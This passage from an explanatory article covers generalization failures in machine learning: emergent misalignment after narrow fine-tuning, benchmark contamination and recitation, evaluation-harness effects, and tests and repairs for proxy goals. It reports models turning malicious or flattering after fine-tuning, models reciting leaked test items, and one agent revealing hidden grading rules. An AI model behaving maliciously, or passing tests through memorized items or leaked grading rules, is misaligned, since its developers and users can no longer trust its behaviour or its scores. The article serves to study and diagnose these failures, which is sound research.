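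They then trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default. Behaviours it later learned under the playful prompt spread further to other prompts. For example, the gap in flattery between that prompt and the others fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. This is evidence that closeness to the default affects how far a behaviour spreads. It is less clear whether "persona" is the right word for what the measure captures, because it compares average internal activity on ordinary web text and would pick up any difference in how the model processes text under the two prompts.

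### Misspecified, wrong but consistent, or both?

The ideal-learner test classifies the insecure code and the malice that follows differently. Given unlimited examples of the same kind, an ideal learner would write insecure code, so if the developer wanted secure code, the data are misspecified. But the examples contain no questions about making money or governing the world. The data are underspecified on those questions, and the model's inductive bias determines how it answers them.

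Whether the malice is also wrong-but-consistent generalization depends on what the developer intended. Suppose a security company wants a model that writes vulnerable programs for testing its scanners but otherwise behaves normally. Every training example matches that intention, but the model learns a broader function that also fits the examples, so this is wrong-but-consistent generalization from correct data. If the developer wanted secure code, the malice isn't wrong-but-consistent generalization, because the training answers contradict the intended function.

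The economics experiment is a cleaner example. If a company wants free-market answers about economics and no other change, the right-leaning data are correct, and the shift on criminal justice is wrong-but-consistent generalization. As in the "perfect labels" experiment, the company could check every answer and find nothing to remove. If the company wanted neutral answers about economics and didn't notice the slant, its data were also misspecified.

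Neither case is a clear example of goal misgeneralization. A model that answers maliciously 6% or 20% of the time, for example, isn't competently pursuing a malicious goal. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. The same misalignment rate can therefore come from different learned functions, and it can include answers that are bad only because fine-tuning made the model less capable.

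### How much can anyone predict before training?

Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal activity on a new question was from its average activity on the planned training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how malicious the answers were after fine-tuning. This correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each network. The distance also predicts only which questions are most at risk, not how many answers will be malicious.

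Other early measurements have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from the model's activity before fine-tuning, but they needed scores from the fine-tuned model to learn the relationship. Nadaf found that the first training update predicted which questions would later move toward misaligned answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation reflected how easily the answers to each question change under any training. The prediction also worked for the harmless security-course version, so it can't separate dangerous data from safe data. Reddy and colleagues can trace harmful answers back to insecure-code examples, but only after the fine-tuned model has given those answers.

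Graham and colleagues suggest a preview that takes less compute: show the original model five of the training examples in its prompt and see how its other answers change. For the economics data, the preview usually got the direction of the shift right but underestimated its size, and it missed some topics on which fine-tuning changed the answers substantially. For the insecure-code data, it showed no broad misalignment. They think examples in a prompt can't override safety training the way fine-tuning can. A worrying preview is therefore a good reason to change the data, but finding no problem is only weak evidence that fine-tuning will be safe.

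## What does a high or falling benchmark score show?

Developers usually judge a finished model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A score of 95% shows only that the model got 95% of those items right under those conditions. People use the score to predict how the model will do on other inputs, and the prediction can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's abilities. One check is to write a new version of the test and see whether the score drops.

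### Three parts of a drop

Suppose an image classifier scores 95% on a well-known test and 87% on a new test that someone built in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a drop like this into three parts. With the signs arranged so that a drop is positive, the formula is

accuracy drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

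where

adaptivity gap = true error on the old source − error on the old test

distribution gap = true error on the new source − true error on the old source

sampling gap = error on the new test − true error on the new source

If the true error is 6% for the old source and 12.5% for the new one, the gaps are 1, 6.5 and 0.5 points, which add up to the drop of 8. (Recht and colleagues call the last part the generalization gap, but that name more often means the difference between training error and true error.)

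The adaptivity gap is overfitting to the test set, and it can arise even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on the same 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 90.75% by luck alone. If the team publishes that version, the published score will be about 0.75 percentage points too high. The gap could grow over many years if each team starts from the last team's winner.

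A developer with one model can observe only the two test scores, so they can't tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. The sampling gap is easier to bound. For a model with 90% accuracy on 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of several points.

### New tests for old benchmarks

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, which had been in heavy use for almost ten years. The original photographs came from a larger collection organized by keyword. The researchers worked out how common each keyword was in CIFAR-10 and drew about 2,000 unused photographs in the same proportions. One of them picked candidates following the original instructions, and another checked the choices. They also removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10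 images.

The deep networks they tested lost roughly 4 to 10 points. Standard networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best one fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The obvious suspect was a decade of tuning on the same test, but the pattern across models counted against it. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning, so if their gains had come from adapting to the old test, those gains should have shrunk on the new photographs. Instead they grew. In the 2019 study, which added more models, the relationship was close to a straight line:

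new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that scores 93% on the old test should therefore score 84.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 97% should score 91.2%, so a 4-point lead grows to nearly 7 points.

The smaller drops in accuracy don't show that newer models were more robust. The network that fell from 97.1% to 93.0% made 2.4 times as many errors on the new test, while an older one that fell from 88.5% to 77.5% made about twice as many. The argument against adaptivity requires only that progress on the old test carried over to the new one, but as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an adaptivity gap of about the same size in every model.

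They think the distribution gap explains most of the drop. On ImageNet, where a new test set lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, they tried three ways of choosing images from one pool of photographs. Paid workers had marked which photographs showed a given class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the images workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower for images that at least 70% of workers selected, and 11.8 points lower for a set chosen to match the original's selection rates. Even when all the images are correctly labelled, a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include can change the score by about 14 points.

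That experiment doesn't explain the original drop, because the set with the largest drop was also the one whose selection rates most closely matched those of the old test. Something else made those images harder. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so whatever made the new images harder affected the models much more than it affected people.

### When the test is in the training data

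The image models had separate training and test sets, and developers learned about the test only through scores, which reveal little about individual items. A language model may train on the test questions and answers, because its developers collect text from much of the public web. Contamination, in which test items or close equivalents appear in the training data, can therefore produce a much larger gap than tuning did.

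In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers an evaluator who sees only the model's answers to labelled test items, all of which may have been in its training data. Talwar proves that the evaluator can estimate the model's true accuracy only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of the inputs the model will receive. Otherwise the model could have memorized the test and be wrong about nearly everything else. Contamination may not matter much for a transit company's chatbot, because many passengers will ask what a monthly pass costs, and the company needs the right answer whether or not the model has memorized it.

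An evaluator can sometimes do better by asking further questions, even without knowing their answers. If a model may have memorized that 7 × 12 is 84, the evaluator can ask for 7 × 112 and 7 × 100 and subtract the second answer from the first. A model that can multiply will answer 784 and 700, which differ by 84, while a model that has only memorized the original item probably won't produce that difference. Talwar shows that this kind of method works for some classes of problem, but it requires a known relationship between the answers.

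### Equivalents of test items

Developers usually search their training data for test items by matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call soft contamination, which is harder to find. It consists of training items that are worded differently from a test item but would still teach a model to solve it. They searched all the data from the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged which of them were equivalent to it.

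The researchers found equivalents of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests, and of every test problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The true rate for CodeForces is probably higher, since they searched only a small part of the pretraining text. The filters that developers normally use would have removed few of these equivalents. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all the filters together caught 11% of them and under 1% of those for MBPP. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed that error.

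The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain equivalent functions. A programmer who knows Python well will have seen one. Learning from these equivalents is a problem if it makes a model better only at MBPP and not at programming in general.

To find out, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half of a benchmark, with reasoning written by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and its related benchmark was TrueDetective. For MBPP they used HumanEval, another set of programming problems. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

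| Benchmark and added training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR, similar texts that were not equivalents | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
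| MBPP, similar texts that were not equivalents | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on equivalents of half the items raised accuracy by about 22 points on the other half, which had no copies or equivalents in the added data. The model did as well on this half as on the half whose equivalents it had trained on, so this isn't overfitting. The other half is a same-distribution test, and the model passed it because it had learned something that works throughout MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The score is misleading only when someone reads it as a measure of general reasoning.

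The evidence that the gains are "shallow" is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 started near chance on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with the problems the model had already seen, which is consistent with memorization. Training on equivalents of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped with ZebraLogic, or made the model worse.

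The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given test item. They applied this rate to 125 MuSR items, so equivalents made up 500 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples. In three models, accuracy on the other MuSR items ended 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because accuracy fell after training on clean data. Total contamination was also high, because equivalents of items from a single benchmark made up a twentieth of the fine-tuning data.

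### Memorized answers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, produced a purer case of memorization. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Up to about 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies accuracy jumped to near its ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to about zero.

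Sampling temperature and solution length also separated these memorized answers from general ability. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than its most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the accuracy of models with little contamination but cut that of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions are harder to recite from memory because the model can make a mistake at any token. A model with a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token will finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on 400-token solutions. At low temperatures, though, heavily contaminated models could recite even long solutions reliably.

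These signs may be less clear in a large model. The largest model tested here had 344 million parameters and solved almost none of the problems without contamination, so any correct answer was almost certainly memorized. A model that can do the mathematics may also have memorized some solutions, and nobody has shown how ability and memorization would combine. Model size may also help explain why rewording removed the gains here, while Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, could learn from equivalent items.

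The same experiments show that a worse test result can be a good sign. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the separate MATH training set, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test predicted its solutions better, while models that had seen more predicted them worse. On problems with changed numbers, however, fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test, and a developer who looked only at the original test would have missed the learning.

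### Catching a leak

An evaluator without access to the training data has to look for contamination in the model's behaviour. Many detectors check whether the model is unusually confident about the test items. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that these detectors are easy to evade. A little reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence, and most detectors did no better than chance on reasoning models whose last training step was on the test.

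A model that recites test questions can give stronger evidence. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the right answers, although none of these were in the prompt. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced complete copies of 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, and of 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

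The paper then marked every recited item as wrong and recalculated the scores. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. Each drop shows how much of the score came from recited items. It doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without the leak, because the model might have answered many of those items correctly anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for instance, fell from 100% to 3.7%, but ERNIE had solved all of the 3.7% of problems it hadn't recited.

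GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allows a fairer comparison. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when those were counted as wrong. That means it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of those it didn't. Either the leak added only a few points, or ERNIE had also trained on the remaining problems but didn't recite them. The experiment can't tell which, and as the paper notes, finding no recitation doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

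A model can also appear to recite test items it has not memorized. In WinoGrande, a test of common sense, items come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of the items, probably because a model given one sentence of a pair can work out the other.

For models that act as agents, the hidden material may be the marking rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the instructions never mention ranges. When the researchers asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it stated rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

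The paper also reports two models' scores on 89 programming tasks before and after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper presents these drops as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, which would be a distribution gap. To measure the adaptivity gap, the researchers would need to know how much the changes lower the score of a model that has not been exposed to the original tasks.

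### Consistency, setup and marking

Some gaps between scores arise because a model may answer the same question differently from one try to the next, not because test items leaked. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. It will get all five of five tries right on only about 86% of the questions (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A model that always answered the same 97% of questions correctly and always missed the rest would score 97% whether it was graded on one try or on all five. Testing each question once can't distinguish these two models, but the difference matters to someone who relies on the same kind of answer every day.

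*MSQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge across languages and cultures, measures how stable a model's answers are by sampling up to 32 answers to each question. One score counts a question as correct if any of the answers is right, and the other only if all of them are. A larger gap between the two scores means the answers are less stable, but it doesn't show why.

The software around a model can have a larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and aim the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results with two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. It scored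 at most 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, in November 2026.

GPT-6 Astra had the same training in both setups, so its lower score can't show that it lacked the ability to solve the games. It shows that the model often failed when it had to rely on its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring an era of artificial general intelligence based on the adapted score. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing one model's adapted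 score with another's standard score serves neither purpose.

The marking can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for scoring MATH accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, and they helped fix it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on those questions. A model that scored much higher would have to be giving some of the benchmark's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen them.

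Even a correctly marked test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers.

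### What a high score rules out

If a test is clean, correctly marked and large enough for chance to matter little, a high score rules out serious overfitting, because a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail. It also shows that the model is competent on inputs from the same source, at least on most single tries with the same setup.

The score doesn't rule out underspecification or a spurious feature that predicts the answer as well in the test as in training. If the test's marking repeats the errors in the training labels, as the careless annotator's would, the score doesn't rule out misspecified data either.

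A wrong goal can escape a clean test completely. Let *q* be the share of test items that are distinguishing cases. The intended function and its rival get the same mark on every other item, so

difference between their scores ≤ *q*

If *q* is zero, the scores are identical however many items the test contains. For example, *q* would be zero on a test made of new CoinRun levels with the coin still at the end. The agent couldn't rely on memory of the levels, but the test wouldn't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

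More test items help only if the source contains some distinguishing cases. Talwar uses a related idea from learning theory, in which a set of inputs separates two functions if they disagree on at least one of its members. With *n* items drawn at random from a source where a share *q* are distinguishing cases,

chance that the test includes at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, a test of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one on which the intended and rival functions disagree. But a model that follows the rival function can still score about 99%, and a developer would probably mistake the missing 1% for ordinary error.

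## Which tests separate the failures, and which repair fits each?

When a model does badly in use, its developer can run seven tests to look for the cause. The order matters because some results depend on earlier ones. For example, scores for separate groups are hard to interpret until someone has checked the labels behind them.

### 1. Score fresh examples from the same source

If the model scores much worse on fresh examples than in training, it has memorized some of its training examples. That is usually overfitting, though the gap alone doesn't prove that the memorization did harm. If the two scores are about equal, the model has learned a rule that works on data from the training source, and more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

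Equal training and test scores can mislead if test items have leaked into the training data, which contamination checks can partly detect. They can also mislead if the same people labelled both sets and made the same mistakes in both.

### 2. Audit the labels or rewards

To check for misspecified data, someone who understands the intended task relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a sample of 50 will include at least one error 99.5% of the time. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is reassuring, but the error rate could still be nearly 6%. Errors that follow a pattern, such as labeling every cow on sand a "camel", point to misspecified data. Scattered errors matter mostly because a model may memorize them. For a reward, the auditor should also read the model's highest-scoring outputs, because a model that exploits a flaw in the reward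 will produce many outputs that show it.

The audit fails if the auditor has the same blind spot as the annotator. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers weather questions from one station's reports. The station's wind gauge then jams at "no wind". An auditor who had only those reports would approve the answer "no wind", but one who also had readings from a second station could catch the error. A clean audit also doesn't prove that the labelling procedure is sound. The careless annotator would pass if every cow stood on grass, so the auditor should ask the annotator to label a few cows on sand.

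### 3. Break the scores down by group

An average can hide a group on which the model does badly, as it did on Waterbirds.

A low score on the group where the background conflicts with the animal suggests that the model relies on the background. The developer should then check the model's accuracy on the training examples from that group. If the model gets them right, it has memorized them, and if it gets them wrong, it never fitted them. Similar scores in every group are evidence that the model doesn't rely on the background, but it may still rely on other spurious features.

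Scores for small groups are noisy. If a group has 20 test images and the model's true accuracy on it is 75%, a score of 65% or 85% would be unremarkable. A group with no examples doesn't appear in the breakdown, so this test can't reveal that a model relies on the background when every image's background matches its label.

### 4. Build distinguishing cases

The developer now makes cases that distinguish the suspected rival from the intended rule, such as photographs of cows pasted onto sand. If the answers follow the background, the model has learned the rival. If they follow the animal, the developer can reject that rival, at least for inputs like these. If they follow neither, the model may be unable to handle the new inputs.

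Random guessing between two classes gets about half right, so a score far below 50% suggests systematic errors. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on birds against plain grey, so it could recognize the birds but often classified images by their backgrounds instead.

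Editing an input can have side effects. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a digit above a second picture, and they point out that blacking out the digit doesn't necessarily remove its influence. The network had learned to tell 0 from 1, and an empty space looks more like a 1 because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A useful control is to paste some cows onto different grass. If the model fails on those too, the pasting may be the problem.

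### 5. Retrain with new seeds

Next, the developer trains the same pipeline several times and compares the models on the distinguishing cases. If the models follow different rules, the pipeline is underspecified, and some of its runs may already be good enough to use. With two equally likely rules, five runs have a 94% chance of producing both. If only one run in ten learns the intended rule, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing both.

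Agreement is harder to interpret, because the inductive bias can lead to the same choice every time, as it did for the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. Disagreement can also have a mundane cause, such as a run that trained badly, which the ordinary test should reveal.

### 6. Check the ability with light tuning

This step applies Shah and colleagues' definition of capability. The tuning could be a better prompt or a little training on a small dataset. If it works, the model probably had the ability and wasn't using it. Otherwise, the failure looks more like lost or missing competence than a wrong goal.

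The tuning examples may teach the skill, so the developer should tune an untrained model on the same examples for comparison. Unsuccessful tuning can also mislead, especially if the developer changes only the last layer. *Freeze then Train*, a 2022 paper on this method, argues that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one. Otherwise the last layer receives too little information about the core feature.

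Kirichenko and colleagues found another limit when they tried to make a network classify objects by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### 7. Score the behaviour against the suspected proxy goal

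Finally, the developer writes the suspected proxy goal as a reward function and uses it to score the model, but not to train it. If the model earns a high proxy reward and a low intended reward in situations where the two goals conflict, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. If it earns little of either reward, it may have lost its skills or be pursuing some other goal.

It helps to measure competence separately. Langosco and colleagues counted how often their CoinRun agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often they missed a moved coin but still reached the end. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't set a threshold for "low" reward. A developer should therefore choose a reference point before looking at the results, such as the reward of an agent that can't see the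 coin. Even when an agent scores highly on a proxy goal, its behaviour may also fit other goals.

### The five cow-and-camel classifiers

Applied to the five versions of the cow-and-camel project, four of the tests give a different combination of results for each:

| Version | Accuracy in training and on fresh photographs (%) | Label audit | Errors on balanced backgrounds | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
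| 1. Lookup table | 100, 50 | No errors | Scattered | Similar score, different errors |
| 2. Mislabelled set | 100, 100 | 10% wrong, all on conflicting backgrounds | Every conflicting background | Same rule |
| 3. Memorized exceptions | 100, 90 | No errors | Every conflicting background | Same rule |
| 4. Open choice | 100, 100 | No errors | None, or every conflicting background | Different rules |
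| 5. Settled choice | 100, 100 | No errors | Every conflicting background | Same rule |

Testing on new photographs reveals the failures of both the lookup table and the model with memorized exceptions. Breaking the errors down by group then distinguishes the two, because only the model with memorized exceptions makes all its errors on conflicting backgrounds.

The models from the mislabelled set and the settled choice both score 100, 100 and 50, and both follow the background. The label audit separates the two cases because it finds errors only in the mislabelled set. Testing on correctly labelled fresh photographs also separates them, because the model from the mislabelled set drops to 90% while the other stays at 100%.

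No audit can separate the open choice from the settled choice, because their data are equally ambiguous between the two rules. An unlucky model from the open choice can also behave exactly like one from the settled choice. Only retraining shows that the open choice's pipeline sometimes learns the shape rule, while the settled choice's pipeline never does.

Scoring the answers by background confirms the diagnosis. On photographs with conflicting backgrounds, the answers of a model that follows the background match it 100% of the time, while the lookup table's match it about half the time. Light tuning mainly helps the developer estimate how much work the repair will take. It doesn't separate the versions, because the result depends on whether each network has learned anything about animal shapes, perhaps from earlier training on other photographs.

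### Repairs

The repair for ordinary overfitting is more data of the same kind or regularization. More data helps because a real network usually learns more of the pattern as its sample grows. A literal lookup table would need replacing, since it would store the new photographs and still guess on any others. For the mislabelled set, the developer has to correct the labels and fix the procedure that produced them.

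One repair can uncover another failure. Correcting the 100 wrong labels leaves 900 photographs with matching backgrounds and 100 with conflicting ones, the same data as in the version with memorized exceptions. The retrained model could memorize the corrected photographs and keep using the background, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

For memorized exceptions, the usual repair is to give the conflicting groups more influence. The developer can reweight or resample them, use memorization-aware training, or refit the last layer on balanced groups. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several such methods, with these accuracies in per cent:

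| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, to choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

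All three repairs greatly improve performance on the worst group but somewhat lower the average. They all use group labels, at least to choose settings, so someone must already have identified the misleading feature.

Reweighting can't help with the open or settled choice because there are no conflicting photographs to reweight. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help either. In the open choice, the developer can use distinguishing cases to pick a run that learned the shape rule. In the settled choice, no run learned that rule, so the developer has to add distinguishing cases to the training data or change the inductive bias. Adding those cases is also safer in the open choice, since the next retraining may not learn the shape rule.

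The number and variety of added cases both matter. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, but it wasn't in every maze. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around the corner of a maze. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

### A better planner with the wrong goal

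*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why improving a model's general competence can backfire as a response to some failures. Its example is an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model estimates how good each outcome is. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses one that the reward model rates highly.

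If an agent fails because its transition model is poor, a better one should help. But if its reward model is biased, better predictions make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. Suppose the reward model favours touching ten coloured spheres, when each touch actually deducts a point. If the agent predicts its own movements poorly, it reaches four spheres and loses four points, but if it predicts them better, it reaches all ten and loses ten points.

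The argument is clearest for an agent with separate models for prediction and reward, like the one in the example, where the repair belongs in the reward model. Many agents, including the ones in CoinRun, choose actions without an explicit planning step, which makes it harder to tell which part of the network has been improved. Still, the argument is a good reason to check for a wrong goal before working on the agent's skills.

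### Minimax-regret training

Adding distinguishing cases by hand requires someone to know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find such cases automatically, using the agent's regret:

regret in a level = best achievable average reward − the agent's average reward

Suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the corner. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and it has learned to go to the corner. Ignoring the small penalty for slow routes, its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it isn't. Standard training does little to correct the mouse because levels with the cheese elsewhere are rare, but an adversary that chose levels to maximize regret would always pick them.

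Minimax-regret training looks for the agent whose worst-case regret is smallest:

minimize over agents [ maximum over mixes of levels ( average regret ) ]

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within *ε* of this minimum earns within *ε* of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. An agent that acted optimally in every level would have no regret, so the minimum is zero. An agent within *ε* of it therefore has regret of at most *ε* on the adversary's worst mix, and no more than that on the mix it meets in use. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker.

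The adversary needs to maximize regret, not just minimize reward. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimized reward, it filled about 80% of its collection with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An impossible maze has no regret, because no agent could have done better.

### How the method chooses levels

The researchers tested two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between training the agent on these levels and sampling new ones to estimate the agent's regret on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments, the edits could change things like the walls and the mouse's starting position, but couldn't turn an ordinary level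 into a distinguishing one.

Both methods require the best achievable reward. One estimate used the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. The other used a graph algorithm to calculate the exact value, which is possible in small mazes but seldom in realistic tasks.

The three environments were mazes on a 13×13 grid:

- In the corner maze, the mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top-left corner.
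- In the dish maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and touching either one ended the episode.
- In keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

Standard training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner maze. Every regret-based method learned it with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

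Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, extra steps gradually corrected the failure under standard training when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The agent's input also affected the result. The researchers represented the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which biased the agent toward the dish. When each had one channel, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares.

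### Using proxy reward to confirm the diagnosis

A low reward on distinguishing levels could mean that the agents had lost their skills, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two more checks. The agents did well on ordinary levels in almost every condition. On distinguishing levels, the researchers also scored the agents by the proxy goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. The proxy reward was high where the true reward was low, which is good evidence that the agents were still competent and were pursuing the proxy.

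The check was rougher in keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to define. The researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. Distinguishing levels have at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse was collecting too many.

The repair can also be overdone. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on the ordinary levels, which had few keys and many chests. A developer should therefore add distinguishing cases without removing the ordinary ones.

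### Where minimax-regret training fails

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own record. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the estimated regret is zero but the true regret is two, so the adversary neglects the levels the agent most needs to train on.

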